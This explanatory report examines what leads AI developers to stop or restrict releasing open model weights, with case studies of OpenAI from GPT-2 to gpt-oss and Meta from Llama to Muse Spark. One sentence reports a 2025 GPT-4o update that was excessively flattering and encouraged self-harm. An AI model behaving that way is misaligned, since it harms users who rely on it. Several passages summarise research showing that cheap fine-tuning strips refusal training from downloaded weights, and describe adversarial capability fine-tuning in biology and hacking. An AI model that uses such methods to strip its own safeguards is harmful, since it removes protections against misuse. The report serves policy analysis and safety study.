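# What triggers a developer to stop openly releasing model weights

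## What releasing model weights means and how a developer can stop

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Meta helped popularise the practice for large language models when it released Llama in 2023, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to it in January 2025 with its R1 model. Anthropic has always kept the weights of its Claude models private. Other developers published weights for a while and then stopped, slowed down or attached conditions, and a few later started again. They often mention safety when they explain these decisions publicly, while outside observers tend to suspect financial or political motives.

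### What a download gives that an API does not

A language model is essentially "an enormous collection of numbers" (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). During training, an algorithm adjusts these billions or trillions of numbers until the model can predict text well. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 4, the file can be several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

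Users of a closed model never receive its weights. They use the model through an app or through an API, which lets their programs send requests to a model running on someone else's servers. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, or train it further on their own examples, but the training happens on the developer's machines and under the developer's rules.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can keep confidential data in-house, fine-tune the model without asking, and keep using it for as long as the hardware lasts. API customers can lose access when the developer retires a model. AI Central notes that when Anthropic retired two Claude models in mid-2026, every application built on them had to migrate or break. Some research on how models work internally also requires the weights.

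Few people can use published weights directly, because running a large model takes specialised chips, engineers and monitoring. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes those able to turn the weights into a working service as "an important but small subset" of AI customers. Everyone else depends on a company that hosts the model. Criminals face the same difficulty, but only up to a point, because one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result for others to run.

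### Why safeguards come off and a release cannot be undone

Developers of closed models filter inputs and outputs on the server, have staff watch for abuse and close accounts, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Of these protections, only the training is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters.

Fine-tuning can then remove the refusals cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several demonstrations. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 in computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken safeguards. Zhan and colleagues removed protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning API, but the owner of a closed model can shut off that access afterwards.

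Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive tampering, with modest success so far. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of these methods withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when independent teams attack them. It adds that an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that lasts thousands of steps.

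Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better than adding defences after training, since a downloader cannot reactivate what a model never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the advantage at ten times, with some risk to useful abilities. Filtering seems to work well for whole scientific fields, such as the biology behind weapons, but much less well for simple tendencies like toxic language. Nobody yet knows how to filter out offensive computer security skills while keeping the defensive ones, because they are largely the same skills. A model that lacks certain knowledge can also still use it when a user supplies the relevant textbook.

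All this weighs so heavily on the decision to release because a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found the update excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published four months later, which is downloaded over three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

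A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards, so "stopping" the release of weights always means handling the next model differently.

### Open weights, open source and licences

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more. Under its definition for AI, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Developers must also publish the training code and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, which few do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the data requirement. One exception outside that sample is OLMo, from the American research institute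 Ai2, which publishes the weights, data and code together.

The licence is a separate matter from the files, and it comes in three main types:

- **Permissive** licences let people use, change, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences are the usual ones. DeepSeek uses the first and OpenAI's gpt-oss the second.
- **Custom** licences add the developer's own conditions. Some ban certain uses or require a credit such as "Built with Llama". Others contain a revenue gate, which obliges a company to sign a separate agreement once its sales pass a set amount.
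- **Non-commercial** licences allow research and private use only. Meta released the first LLaMA on such terms in February 2023.

Nathan Lambert, who helped build OLMo, notes in *Open Language Models* (2026) that courts have tested little of this and that the branding rules have largely not been followed.

### Why companies give costly models away

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer needs a reason to release one openly. The best-known reason is that people buy more of a company's product when the things that complement it are cheaper. Google gave away the Android phone system because phones lead people to Google's search and advertising. Meta also sells advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Nvidia may have the most durable version of this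 motive, since everyone who runs an open model needs chips.

Newer companies mostly want to be noticed. One good open model can win users and attention without a sales force. *What comes next with open models*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, remarks that many AI companies have raised large sums with less to show. Openness can also help with hiring. Lambert lists a distinctive career path among his own reasons for building open models.

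Scarce computing power is another motive for releasing weights, especially in China, where American export controls have limited access to advanced chips since 2022. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it ran out of capacity, but it still planned to publish the weights within the week. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that once the weights are public, cloud companies elsewhere can serve the model on their own chips. Moonshot can keep selling its own service alongside theirs.

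Some developers also release weights on principle, because they believe that open models speed up science or that no small group should control so powerful a technology. Zuckerberg made the second argument in an August 2026 essay, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026).

None of these reasons for releasing weights is permanent. Subsidising a complement is harder to justify when developing a model costs billions, and harder still when the company starts selling access to the model itself. A firm that released weights to win users will eventually want those users to pay. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. A firm that gets enough chips no longer needs other companies' chips to run its model, and may come to see the cloud companies hosting it as competitors. Companies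 also compromise on their principles. Zuckerberg's essay appeared four months after Meta had launched a flagship model without releasing its weights.

Not every company with a product to sell will stop releasing weights. Moonshot and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, both sell popular coding subscriptions to models whose weights anyone can download. This works because most customers would rather pay for a cheap service than run a huge model themselves. How long this will remain true is one of the main uncertainties in forecasting which developer stops next.

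### The forms a restriction takes

Developers have many options short of ending open releases. One is to release a model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Z.ai cited the risk of misuse, let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights last. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so the account is partly its own. Meta took another route the same month by publishing Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop, which the technology writer Siegler called well short of Meta's best.

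| Form | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Publishes smaller versions first and larger ones later | OpenAI, GPT-2, 2019 |
| Delay | Launches the model as a service and publishes the weights later | Z.ai, GLM-5.3, 2026 |
| Withholding the largest model | Publishes a smaller model and keeps the strongest | Meta published Muse Glimmer before the stronger Muse Spark 1.2, 2026 |
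| Tighter licence | Publishes the weights on stricter terms than before | Z.ai went from the MIT licence for GLM-5.2 to one that requires a security review of companies with revenue above $10 billion for GLM-5.3 |
| Exclusion of a region | Denies the licence to users in certain places | Meta's terms for the image-reading Llama 3.2 models exclude people and companies based in the European Union |
| Removal of dangerous knowledge | Filters the training data before release | OpenAI, gpt-oss, 2025 |
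| Withdrawal after release | Takes the files down | Microsoft researchers removed WizardLM-2 in 2024 after realising they had skipped a required toxicity test |
| Full closure | Publishes no weights for a new flagship, its most capable public model | Meta, Muse Spark, April 2026 |

A developer's choice among these options can suggest its motive. A stricter licence can bring in money from law-abiding companies but does little to deter a criminal who already has the weights. Filtering the training data addresses misuse but doesn't stop rivals from hosting the model for profit. Full closure addresses both misuse and competition, so the motive for it is the hardest to infer.

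### Four suspected triggers and how to test for them

A trigger is the change without which the developer would probably not have restricted its weights, which may differ from the reason the developer gives. There are four main possible triggers.

**Dangerous capability.** A developer may withhold a model's weights because the model is too good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon. Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because they should be judged by what a well-equipped attacker could make them do after fine-tuning. However, a release adds little danger if equally able models can already be downloaded.

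**State pressure.** Governments can forbid releases, discourage them or make them awkward. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a Chinese crackdown since R1, "yet the open releases have kept coming". He also warns against reading too much into President Xi Jinping's praise of open source in July 2026, since Xi called in the same speech for AI to stay secure and controllable. US officials debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

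Rivals can copy an open model, adapt it and undercut its maker. According to Fortune, this is why most leading laboratories keep their models private.

An incident, such as a known case of misuse, a public complaint or a mistake, can lead a developer to pull a model or hold back the next one. Misuse alone is evidently not enough. Developers still publish image models, even though altered open-weight ones have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues.

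Four questions help to tell these apart. What did the developer say? What happened shortly before the decision, such as a test result, a new law, a change of business plan or a scandal? Did similar developers under the same pressure do the same? Did the developer later reverse the decision?

Comparison with similar developers usually gives the strongest evidence of why a developer stopped. If a government rule forced one Chinese company to stop releasing weights, similar Chinese companies should have stopped too. If they kept releasing equally strong models, the cause probably lies inside the company. Timing is weaker evidence, because several things tend to change at once in this industry. For instance, when Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2025), he was writing about safety, but the commercial case against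 openness was just as easy to make at the time.

A company that closes a model on safety grounds and reopens it a year later was not necessarily insincere. Others may have released something equally capable in the meantime, in which case holding back no longer protects anyone. Mozilla estimates that open models need only a little over four months to match the best closed ones. A developer's motive is even harder to identify when it has given in to private pressure from officials, because the pressure may leave no public trace and the developer may prefer to talk about safety or strategy.

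## OpenAI from the staged release of GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI was among the first developers to withhold a language model's weights for fear of misuse. It published the full weights of that model, GPT-2, nine months later, in November 2019. The next year it withheld the weights of a stronger model, GPT-3, and sold access to it instead. In August 2025 it published language model weights again with gpt-oss, but not those of its best model. OpenAI explained most of these choices in writing at the time. Private emails and interviews have since become public, so outsiders can check its stated reasons against an unusually full record.

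### Four stages in nine months

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a given opening for several paragraphs, and about half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It called this an experiment and acknowledged that the decision might be wrong and that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. It hoped mainly to gain time for discussion.

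| Date in 2019 | Parameters released | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The larger versions might be misused |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Partners had studied the risks, and more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The full model was only slightly more convincing, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

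The argument OpenAI added in May concerned what other people could build, not how harmful GPT-2 was. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. Students replicated GPT-2 too. Connor Leahy at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published its version, partly to show that replication was feasible, according to OpenAI's own report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). By November, larger models than GPT-2 were public, and OpenAI carried out the last stage of its release partly to give other developers a complete example to learn from.

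### How convincing and how detectable the text was

Between release stages, OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with four outside partners. Two of them, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, studied bias and detection. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article from its opening paragraphs, picked the three or four most readable of every twenty results, and asked people whether the stories were credible. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' stories around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real articles. OpenAI's August announcement reports a slightly wider gap between GPT-2 and the newspaper for one group of readers, 72% against 83%.

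Kreps and McCain then repeated the work without hand-picking the stories, which is closer to how a spammer would operate. On a ten-point credibility scale, the three models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from smallest to largest. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story sounded plausible, so the largest model gained little from being more accurate. OpenAI said the small difference between the two largest models made it more inclined to release the full model.

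Detection went less well. A simple classifier labelled 88% of test passages correctly for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. A better detector, which OpenAI published with the full model, reached about 95%, but OpenAI had written in August that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% or more. A detector that is wrong about 5% of genuine posts would mistakenly flag 50,000 in a million.

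The fourth partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and got consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector caught only a small share of the propaganda, but it almost never mistook human writing for machine text, so even a few flagged posts from one network would be grounds for suspicion.

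OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code and no large-scale abuse. Most of the people discussing this lacked the skill to do it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The report adds that states and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

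These results did not clearly favour release. In August OpenAI wrote that the credibility findings made it more cautious about releasing language models, and published the 774-million-parameter model in the same post. In November it released the full model with a detector that fell short of OpenAI's own standard. Since February, though, others had replicated GPT-2 and nobody had visibly done harm with it. Safety concerns still best explain the delay, since OpenAI had no commercial product to protect in 2019. The replications probably did as much to end it as the partners' research did.

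### What critics said, and how the decision looks now

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described language researchers' reaction to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 as largely negative. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get press coverage. Hugh Zhang made a more substantial objection, which the newsletter Dynamically Typed summarised and endorsed in *#8*. Zhang argued that people cope with doctored photographs because everyone knows how easy they are to make, and that an open release would teach the same lesson about text. He thought secrecy would leave the technology to states and large organisations. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media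 for the truth.

As far as the public record shows, the critics were right about GPT-2 itself. Solaiman and colleagues even attributed the early talk of misuse to the press attention that followed the announcement. Zhang's prediction about secrecy was less accurate, because students rebuilt the model within months. Their replication also weakens OpenAI's position, since withholding weights achieves little when a student can reproduce them.

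*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that some researchers still recommended staged release four years after GPT-2, and gives an example of how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked after twelve days. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in 2026 in much the same way as OpenAI had released GPT-2, though GLM-5.3 was far more capable.

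### GPT-3 and the case for revenue as the trigger

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, seven months after it finished releasing GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI did not publish the weights. In September, Microsoft (2020) announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) assured existing customers that the deal would not affect their API access.

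When it launched the API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models. Selling access would pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that few organisations could run them. An API would also let OpenAI cut off customers who misused the models.

The size of the models explains why OpenAI offered an API but not why it withheld the weights, since it could have released them too, as Moonshot and Z.ai do today. In a later comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) quoted the passages about money and misuse but left out the one about size. That leaves revenue and safety as the possible reasons for withholding the weights.

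There is evidence that safety was one reason OpenAI withheld weights. The company reviewed customers' applications before launch and banned uses such as harassment and spam. Later, working with Microsoft, it found state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and cut off their access. OpenAI had also expected to become less open well before it had anything to sell. On 2 January 2016, weeks after the company was founded, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and other founders about an article that warned against open-sourcing everything, because someone unscrupulous with enough hardware might then build an unsafe AI. Sutskever agreed that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open", and Musk replied "Yup".

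OpenAI (2024) published this exchange while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it had a reason to choose that email. The same email also gives a more practical argument for openness, that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes" (quoted in UPI, 2024). The founders thus saw openness partly as a hiring tool that they would later drop. The email cannot explain why they dropped it in 2020.

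OpenAI's need for money better explains when it stopped openly releasing weights. In early 2017 the founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power. The non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. OpenAI then created a for-profit arm and took investment, mostly from Microsoft. An exclusive licence would have been worth much less to Microsoft if anyone could download the model.

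Sutskever came close to confirming this in March 2023, when OpenAI launched GPT-4 and disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model. Asked why, he told a reporter that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change (Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He also said that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research so openly, and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

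Revenue therefore probably triggered the closure. If OpenAI had feared only misuse, it might well have staged the release again and published the weights once others had caught up. It never released GPT-3's weights, even after far stronger models had become free to download. It did publish the weights of CLIP, which matches images to text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. Those releases fit either explanation, because both models were harder to misuse and less central to what OpenAI was selling.

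### Why OpenAI published weights again in 2025

On 31 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in reply to a Reddit question about releasing weights that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy. He also said that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority (quoted in Willison, 2025). Less than two years earlier, Sutskever had predicted that everyone would come to see open-sourcing as unwise.

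Altman announced an open-weight model in March. The reasons cited for it were commercial. Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, said that start-ups and developers had asked for models they could fine-tune, run on their own premises and use without giving up control of their data (Willison (2025)). Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) much the same, and added that OpenAI found it harder to justify staying fully closed as its lead shrank.

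In July OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of gpt-oss over safety concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. It then published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*, puts the larger model, with 117 billion parameters, on a par with o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models. The smaller model runs on a consumer laptop. OpenAI had only partially returned to open releases, since neither model was its flagship.

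### Fine-tuning gpt-oss to do harm

In 2024, OpenAI told the US government that a proper test of an open-weight model should include the changes an attacker might make to it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, which OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. The researchers imagined an attacker with good engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain gpt-oss-120b extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then retrained the model as that attacker would, using OpenAI's own training methods.

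OpenAI's researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking, using 264 competition-style security puzzles.

The researchers used OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy for rating dangerous abilities, as their standard. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The closed model o3 fell below that level, so the researchers used it for comparison.

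- **Biology.** The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the others. It outscored human experts on written questions about making biological threats but fell short of them at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio it did about as well as o3.
- **Hacking.** Training barely helped. The model scored below o3 on the puzzles, and neither could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. By the researchers' estimate, it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them.

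OpenAI had also halved the amount of some biology-related material in the training data, but this had no clear effect. The model did as well in biology as expected from its general ability.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions stayed below the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues write that the test contributed to the decision to release the models.

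The test was much more demanding than measuring refusal rates, which earlier open releases had usually reported. The researchers acknowledge most of its limits. Their training dataset was fairly small, their software tools were basic, and most of the biology tests measured harmless skills that stand in for dangerous ones. The test also measured only what 2025 methods could get out of the model, and the weights will still be available in later years, when attackers will have better tools.

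### When equal models are already public

The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but often by a small margin. Kimi K2 matched it on practical laboratory knowledge, and all three were within the margin of error on the questions about biological threats. On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss led R1 by three to five points. Only gpt-oss had received the harmful training, so the comparison may overstate its lead. Before that training, at least one other open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

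OpenAI had used the same argument for GPT-2 in May 2019. If a new model adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do with public models, withholding it mostly deprives legitimate users.

The reasoning is sound for a single release, but it fails when many developers use it in turn, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Six releases that each improve on the last by three to five points would add 18 to 30 points in total, yet every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also judging the absolute level of danger.

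The researchers also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, to approximate what attackers might get by tricking a closed model. But OpenAI can ban a customer who tricks o3, so open and closed access are not equally dangerous.

The argument also makes triggers harder to identify, because DeepSeek's publication of R1 both lowered the added risk of an OpenAI release and increased the commercial pressure for one. Both changes favored a release, so the timing alone cannot show which mattered more. The public statements from early 2025 are about competition and customers, and the safety test came afterwards. OpenAI probably chose to release an open model for commercial reasons, while safety concerns determined how long the release took and could have stopped it.

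### No clear successor in 2026

OpenAI probably has no open-weight language model stronger than gpt-oss-120b. Its list of releases shows no open-weight model between 9 July and 4 November 2026, but the evidence for the first half of the year is indirect. In the OpenAI forum thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a user asks for a new gpt-oss trained on the outputs of GPT-5.5, a later closed model. In August 2026, OpenAI still used gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate its own chip in *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*.

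The gap between gpt-oss and OpenAI's flagship model has become very large. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the level above High. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained to hack could not get through a simulated network without hints.

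OpenAI could release a much better model than gpt-oss without surpassing the open-weight models already available. At the start of September 2026, Mozilla counted four open-weight models among the top eight on one widely used index. But a model that strong might reach OpenAI's High threshold, and the policy OpenAI described in 2024 allows it to release such a model only with safeguards that reduce the risk, which is hard to guarantee once the weights are public.

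## Meta from Llama to the closed Muse Spark and back to open weights

From 2023 to 2025 Meta released the weights of all its flagship language models, though at first only to researchers. In April 2026 it launched a new flagship, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights. Four months later it promised to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, and it did so on 15 October. By then it had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, without publishing its weights. Zuckerberg and his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, have explained these decisions mostly in terms of safety and principle. Safety probably contributed to the decision to withhold Muse Spark's weights, but the order of events fits a commercial explanation better.

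### From the LLaMA leak to Llama 3.1

Meta announced the first LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta granted access case by case. About a week later someone posted the files on the message board 4chan. Meta got some copies taken down, but anyone who wanted the weights could still find them.

In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They asked how Meta had weighed the risk of fraud, malware and harassment before it released LLaMA. Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 to almost anyone, including for commercial use. An incident and a political complaint are therefore not always enough to make a developer stop releasing weights.

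Meta never released the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In the Llama 2 paper, Meta described it alongside models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but said it would come later because the company had not had time to test it properly for harmful behaviour. Meta is unlikely to have feared the model's capabilities, since the larger 70-billion model was already public. In August 2023 Meta even released Code Llama, a programming model whose 34-billion version was built from the unreleased model.

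Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July 2024, was the first open-weight model to come close to the best closed ones. Zuckerberg argued for openness in a letter published with it. He didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed platform again, as it had depended on Apple's phones. He thought open models would be safer because more people could inspect them, and that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal the weights anyway. He also expected Llama to become the industry's most advanced model family the following year.

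He also argued in the letter that openness did not undercut Meta's revenue, which would stop being true if Meta started selling access to its models. He had put another condition on his commitment in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not open a model if its abilities changed so much that releasing it seemed irresponsible.

### The 2025 thresholds and the failure of Llama 4

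Meta turned that second condition into a policy on 3 February 2025. Its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) listed catastrophes that AI might make possible, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-protected company network. For each one, it described a threat scenario, meaning how an attacker might use a model to cause it. It then set three levels of risk.

| Level | What the model could do | What Meta would do |
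|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Give no significant help with any threat scenario | Release it |
| High | Give significant help, but not enough to carry a scenario out | Not release it, limit access to a core research team, and try to reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Make a scenario possible that would be impossible without it, in a way Meta could not prevent | Stop developing it |

The policy set no numerical limits because Meta thought the science of testing was too immature for them. Senior managers would decide how much help counted as significant. Meta also wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models", so in early 2025 it still treated open release as normal and the thresholds as exceptions.

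Meta released Llama 4 two months later, on 5 April 2025, in two sizes called Scout and Maverick. It also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters. The launch went badly. Meta had entered a specially tuned version of Maverick in a popular chatbot ranking, not the version people could download. *Life After Llama* recounts that critics also alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated the training data. Meta denied this.

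Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama model it announced, reportedly because the model was too weak rather than too dangerous. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed it because engineers were struggling to make it much better than earlier models. In July the New York Times reported that leaders of Meta's new AI laboratory had discussed abandoning Behemoth in favour of a closed model.

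Zuckerberg created the new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in response to Llama 4. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its co-founder Wang to run Meta's AI work. It then offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Core Memory podcast episode *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) describes Wang as Zuckerberg's "rescue plan" for a company that was falling behind.

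Zuckerberg's remark about being careful what to open-source came a few weeks later, at the end of July. He expected superintelligence to "raise novel safety concerns", as Fortune quotes him, though he still wanted to share its benefits as widely as possible. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* contrasts this with his 2024 argument about revenue, which it notes he made before Meta began to feel it was losing ground. He can hardly have been reacting to a dangerous model, because Meta's biggest problem that summer was that its largest model wasn't good enough.

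### A closed flagship in April 2026

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, after nine months of work. Anyone could use it for free in the Meta AI app, and selected partners could try an API. Meta did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark came fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of economically useful tasks. It scored 52, against 57 for the best models from Google and OpenAI and 53 for Anthropic's. It was further behind in coding.

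Meta's business aims were clear. *Life After Llama* interprets the API preview as a first step towards competing with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. The model also had a shopping mode that used data on people's interests, according to Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang*, which quotes the news site Axios.

Meta did not present the closure as permanent. Zuckerberg wrote on launch day that the Muse family would include "new open source models" (quoted in Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026). Axios reported that Meta planned to release a version of Muse Spark itself under an open-source licence.

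Meta did not initially cite danger as its reason for keeping Muse Spark closed either. Its safety announcement of the same day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), applies one set of standards to open, API and closed releases and does not explain the choice. Wang explained it in a June interview with Bloomberg, saying that the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology, and that other laboratories were running into the same problem (quoted in Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*).

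If Meta saw these risks early in training, it already knew about them in April, when it was planning an open version. The risks therefore better explain a delay than a change of strategy.

### How dangerous Meta judged the model to be

Meta also replaced its 2025 policy on the day it launched Muse Spark. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds losing control of an AI system to the dangers already covered, which were hacking and chemical and biological weapons. The instruction for a model rated High changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Both versions allow a release once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, so the practical difference is smaller than it sounds.

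In some ways the new policy is stricter. A model now counts as High if releasing it "could substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. When Meta considers publishing a model's weights, it must assume that attackers will train the model further. Before release, it must also train the model in dangerous subjects itself to find out how capable it could become. OpenAI ran a similar test on gpt-oss.

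The new policy also changed what counts as a new danger. In 2025 Meta considered only catastrophes that nobody could bring about with existing tools. In the 2026 version, the baseline is what people could do with existing tools but "without access to general-purpose AI", so Meta cannot exclude a catastrophe just because another company's model already makes it possible. That makes it harder to defend a release by pointing to equally capable Chinese models, which was an important part of OpenAI's case for gpt-oss.

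Wang's account of the biological risk agrees with Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, in which the company judged that the model probably reached the High level for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards. Meta rated hacking and loss of control as moderate or lower. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 93.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it completed none of ten more complex attack scenarios.

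Meta reduced the biological risk by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, setting up systems to detect and deter persistent abusers, and monitoring users' behaviour over longer periods. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training would remain in downloaded weights, and fine-tuning can remove it. A High rating therefore gave Meta a good reason under its own policy not to publish the weights in April.

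The same report shows that the added danger might have been small. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the hardest steps in carrying out an attack. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, against 53.3 for the best of the three. On biological threats, the risk that Wang stressed, it scored 50.0, and the same open model was already slightly ahead at 56.3. Both scored 92.0 on the practical side of an operation.

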